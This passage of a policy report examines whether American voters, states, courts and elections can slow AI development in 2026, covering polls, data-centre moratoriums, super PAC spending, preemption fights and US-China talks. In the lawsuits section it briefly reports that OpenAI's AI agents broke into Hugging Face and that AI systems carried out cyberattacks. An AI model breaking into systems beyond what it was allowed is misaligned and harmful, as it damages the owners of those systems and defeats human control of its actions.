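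Fear for one's own job is less common but growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. In a spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 41% of employed people were at least somewhat worried about losing a job or having their hours cut because of AI. The second survey's question also covers reduced hours, which probably explains much of the difference. Both figures matter for salience because people tend to act on an issue when it threatens their income.

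Polls had already found a preference for caution over speed in 2024, before this pessimism. Since then, more people have come to expect that they will be harmed themselves, but this has hardly changed the answers to Gallup's open question. Less than 1% of respondents named computers or technology in most months of 2026, and 1% did in April, August and September, a difference well within the margin of error.

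### Opinion in other countries

AI probably has low salience outside the United States too. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, people mostly named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's biggest problem.

Attitudes to AI itself vary widely between countries. In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Americans were among the most sceptical respondents, but people in other rich Western countries were about as sceptical.

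There are three reasons to discount the Chinese figure. Ipsos recruits online and warns that its respondents in China are more urban, better educated and richer than the general population. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with any statement a pollster shows them, which would inflate the gap with the United States. Finally, the question was about products, and someone who likes an AI translation app may have no opinion on whether China should race the United States to build more powerful systems.

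Fear can also distort people's answers when a question touches on the government. In a 2024 study in The China Quarterly, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of Chinese citizens expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. They then used a list experiment, in which one group sees a list of harmless statements and another sees the same list with a sensitive statement added. People say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion about the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with it. By this measure, support for the Party was between 50% and 70%.

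Opinions about AI products are much less dangerous to express than opinions about the Party, so Chinese enthusiasm for these products is probably real, if smaller than 83%. Honest answers would be harder to get on whether the government should slow its AI programme, because that is a question about state policy. The state also censors the media from which Chinese people form their views, which limits how much they hear about risks or about critics of the programme.

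Even with better polls, it would be unclear whether China would slow down. Chinese leaders sometimes respond to public anger, but no election forces them to, and the Soviet Union kept flying the Tu-144 without consulting the people who lived under its route.

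## What power do voters have over the AI race?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but very few make it their top issue when they vote, and Congress does not vote each year on whether companies may keep building it. Voters still had some effect in 2026. They blocked data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI models, and the governors of New York and Texas paused approvals for new ones. It is much less clear that anyone has slowed the development of the models themselves.

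### Who pays

Opponents of the SST won by persuading Congress to withhold one year's money. AI's opponents can't do the same, because companies and their lenders pay for most of it. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year, and they also spend heavily from their profits. The contracts that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were worth up to $200 million each. If Congress had cancelled all four, the companies would have lost at most $800 million, less than 0.3% of what the cloud companies were borrowing. Such contracts affect which models soldiers use, and on what terms, but not how fast companies build the next ones.

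Washington has more influence through its control of chip exports. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres because they could not import them. Since 19 November, a federal rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill. Chip controls slow Chinese developers without noticeably affecting most Americans, so a politician who fears China can support them without taking a side on how fast American companies should go.

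States and towns control much of what AI companies need at home, including land, permits and tax breaks. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost the state about $3.3 billion. Voters have had most of their success at the state and local level.

### Neighbours against data centres

Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys found that the share of American adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. In both surveys, about 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate it (Rozansky, 2026, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*). The rise in opposition therefore seems to come from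 feelings about having a data centre nearby rather than from a new fear of AI.

Gallup's figure from the spring was higher still. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Gallup asked about AI data centres in particular, which may explain part of the difference. The 48% may matter more than the total, since people with strong feelings are the ones who turn up at council meetings. However, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people claim to know a lot about data centres.

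Local opponents have blocked or delayed many data center projects. Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, counts them each quarter. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 between January and March, worth about $130 billion, roughly the total for all of 2025. The second-quarter figure fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, still more than half of the large projects that the group began tracking in those months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Researchers also found 843 opposition groups, in every state except Hawaii. The project totals combine cancelled projects with ones that may only open late, so they overstate what the companies have lost.

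Several states then took up the idea of a moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects.

| 2026 | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the year | Maine: statewide moratorium | Legislators passed it and the governor vetoed it |
| July | New York: a pause of up to a year on data centres that need more than 50 megawatts | The governor imposed it by executive order |
| August | Texas: a pause on approvals until the state has audited planned projects | The governor ordered it, and widened it in September |
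| November | 41 local ballot measures on data centres | Voters went against data centres in 40 |

Fifty megawatts is about what 40,000 American homes use on average. When New York's governor ordered a moratorium on data centers, large electricity users seeking a total of more than 12,000 megawatts were waiting to join the state's grid, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) attributes the order to concerns about the environment and the grid.

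Texas provides better evidence that a politician gave way to voters. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, was running for re-election against Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit* (2026) reports that he cited grid reliability when he paused approvals of new data centres as opposition grew. Seven weeks later he extended the pause to environmental permits, which Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, describes as the latest of his escalating efforts to slow the projects before the election. This looks like rational anticipation, though Hinojosa won. KUT's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated in August that the pause could delay about 300 large data centres, while many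 others fell outside it.

On 3 November, voters decided local ballot measures on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in ten states, while Ruddock finds direct votes in thirteen states. In Ohio, Conserve Ohio, a group with supporters in both parties, backed charter changes in ten cities and villages to restrict very large data centres. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the speed of the expansion.

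None of these reasons is about the race with China, and companies may be able to buy off some of the opposition. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports an October poll in which support for statewide moratoriums softens if companies promise to pay for the electricity that utilities supply because of them and to reduce local environmental damage. If that is right, voters are partly bargaining over the terms on which data centers are built. They have constrained where and when companies build, but the counts of blocked projects don't show whether a local refusal has ever made a company train a model later than it planned.

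### States against Washington

States can also regulate the developers directly. In 2025 California and New York passed laws that require companies with the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Many companies prefer a single national rule, and President Trump argues that differing state laws hold back American AI. Supporters of a national rule first tried to get Congress to ban state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate removed the proposed ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

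The administration then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these federal measures is a statute.

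Colorado's 2024 law was meant to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. Butler's group says the replacement drops many safety and testing requirements. The legislature had already amended the law once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat that had already begun. Even so, the episode shows how the administration can affect a state law without winning in court.

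Public opinion is mostly on the side of the states. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a survey from just before the election, which found that most Americans want more regulation of AI and data centres, and that distrust of the big technology companies crosses party lines. Members of Congress have moved slowly in the same direction. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

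The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan are now sponsoring, is narrower. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still regulate businesses that use AI and protect children. On 19 November, sixteen days after the Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. This is the most direct link so far between the election and AI policy, but it is only a proposal. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found in September that members were more willing to regulate, though the process might not be quick. The president could also veto any bill that Congress passes.

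### The November elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. AI was rarely the main campaign issue, as Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Data centres came up more often, usually in arguments about the cost of living. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, linked them to wider worries about affordability, and James Talarico, the next senator from Texas, wants to end his state's tax exemption for them. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data centre construction, and Maine's will replace the governor who vetoed such a pause.

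A less prominent contest in Georgia may have more practical effect. Democrats won a third seat on the five-member Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's main electricity company, and took control for the first time since 1996. They had won the other two in special elections in 2025, when data centres' effect on electricity bills became a central issue. Commissioners help decide who pays for the power plants that data centres need. They answer to voters on little except electricity, whereas a president or senator can take an unpopular position on data centres and still win re-election on other issues.

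The AI industry's super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate, spent $79 million to influence the elections for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

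Leading the Future's biggest bet on a close general election was in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network had spent more, over $8.1 million, in a June primary in New York to oppose Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The money may have helped defeat Bores without giving the seat to someone with a different position on AI safety.

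The evidence that voters rejected the AI industry is weaker than the headlines suggest. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, including those backed by Public First, which suggests that the swing to the Democrats mattered more than AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side with AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of the twelve close races called by the next morning. But more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where the results are little evidence either way.

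The failure of the AI industry's midterm spending could still matter for the next Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics after a backlash in both parties. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If members of Congress stop fearing this money, the industry will lose one way to offset unfavourable public opinion.

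Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote, which Smith links to the change of control in Congress. Share prices can fall for other reasons, and the Bank of England had already thought some of them overvalued. But companies that depend on lenders and shareholders have to care whether those investors expect stricter rules, so elections can indirectly affect private investment.

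### Lawsuits

On 12 November four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new AI models. The complaint quotes company leaders' own warnings and describes cyberattacks by AI systems. The groups argue that "[n]o other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (quoted in Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, emphasises biological weapons and hacking in its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

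The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they name five practices they consider unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

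The plaintiffs will probably struggle to win. Since 2004, private parties who sue under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and a catastrophe that has not happened has caused no such loss. A judge would also have to decide a question about the whole industry that courts usually leave to legislators. But a case can have effects before a verdict, for example by forcing companies to hand over documents about the risks they saw.

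Four days later California sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards. Courts are more used to suits over past events, but such suits are also less likely to stop anyone from building AI. Opponents of restrictions can go to court too, as xAI and the Justice Department did in Colorado, and in 1977 the courts overruled the New York airport authority that had kept Concorde out.

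### The argument about China

*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. It also reports that he has encouraged the companies to police themselves, while expressing some openness to more guardrails. His argument depends on the assumptions that China would not slow down too and that the American lead is too short to give up part of it for safety. Most Americans consider keeping AI under human control more important than competing with China, but few vote on either issue, so he has little electoral reason to change his mind.

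Boeing never asked Congress to slow the SST, but some AI company leaders have called for a slowdown so that safety measures and regulation can catch up. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and developers would pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

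One proposal was to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could also stay within a perplexity limit by shifting effort to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The dispute matters because a limit based on a poor measure would not work well.

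Neither proposal gives voters a role, and neither binds anyone yet. Public hostility may have pushed the companies to act, since the proposals came weeks after the election and the lawsuit, but they also had other reasons, including the July break-in and the fear that a competitor would not stop. Brockman's position is also unclear. He signed a proposal for limits a few weeks after an election in which he was among the biggest donors to a network that wants light regulation. His donations and his signature are consistent if he wants companies to set their own limits.

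The United States and China have meanwhile begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

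### Does the past carry over?

Some writers think history supports the case for restraint. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies have often held back technologies that promised money or power, such as human cloning and nuclear energy. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI and law, makes a similar case in *Paths Untaken* (2022). The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, compares AI with the atomic bomb in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage and thinks the United States must keep its lead over China.

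The missile sites of 1969 are the closest precedent for the data centre disputes. The Army moved its sites away from the suburbs but kept building the system. Data centres are easier to stop, because a private developer normally needs the consent of a town or county, while the federal government can take land for a missile base. But they are also easier to move. The Sprint missile had to stand near the city it defended, whereas a model trained in one state can serve customers anywhere. Local refusals will slow AI only if they leave developers short of computers overall. This could happen, since opponents have organised in 49 states and there are similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. TechSpot's report describes local opposition as a material obstacle to the industry's plans.

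AI has many expert critics, and they can quote the people who run the companies, which ought to make them more persuasive than the SST's critics were. Yet a year of such warnings has produced no federal law. AI's critics seem not to have done what the Coalition Against the SST did in 1970, when it tied the experts' case to something voters already disliked. Data centres have angered many of their neighbours, but mainly over electricity and land, and stricter safety tests would not address those complaints.

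Elections can still frighten politicians, as Abbott's pause suggests, but slowing AI is harder than stopping the SST was. The SST's opponents only had to block its funding. Those who want to slow AI must get a law through both houses and past a president who opposes slowing down, or find two-thirds of each house to override him. The veto points that used to help a programme's opponents now mostly help the developers, except in the effort to override state laws. There the industry needs Congress to act, and so far the industry has failed.

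Private money weakens the comparison, but less than it first appears to. Developers don't face an annual vote on their funding, but they have to satisfy zoning boards, utility commissions and lenders. Private backers may also be quicker than governments to leave a bad investment. Most airlines dropped their options on Concorde in 1973, while the British and French governments were still paying for it. But lenders leave when they expect to lose money, so they may keep funding a dangerous or unpopular product if it is profitable.

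The military argument is stronger. AI has obvious military uses, which could give it what Horwitch calls a shield against protest. But military value did not save Safeguard, and Congress trimmed SDI every year. Residents of Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, are also fighting a data centre that the state university is promoting with Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. If Aschenbrenner is right that the government will eventually take over AI development, as it did with the bomb, Congress would again vote on it every year. That might not help voters much, since the Manhattan Project was secret and most members of Congress did not know what they were funding.

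The pace of AI development is a problem mainly for Congress. Opponents of the SST had nearly eight years between Kennedy's announcement and the final votes, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. A year after Trump's order against state AI laws, Congress has passed nothing to support or reverse it. The public and the states have moved faster. Opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months, and New York's governor stopped the largest projects with one order.

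The rival is the hardest part of the comparison. Letting the Soviet Union continue with the Tu-144 did the United States no harm, but nobody can be confident that a Chinese lead in AI would be as harmless. The ABM Treaty is the more useful precedent because Soviet leaders accepted limits even though they had no voters to please. In China's account of the Shenzhen talks, quoted by Thorbecke, AI should stay "always under human control". About eight in ten Americans want their government to ensure this, but neither government has yet published a limit that would bind it to do so.
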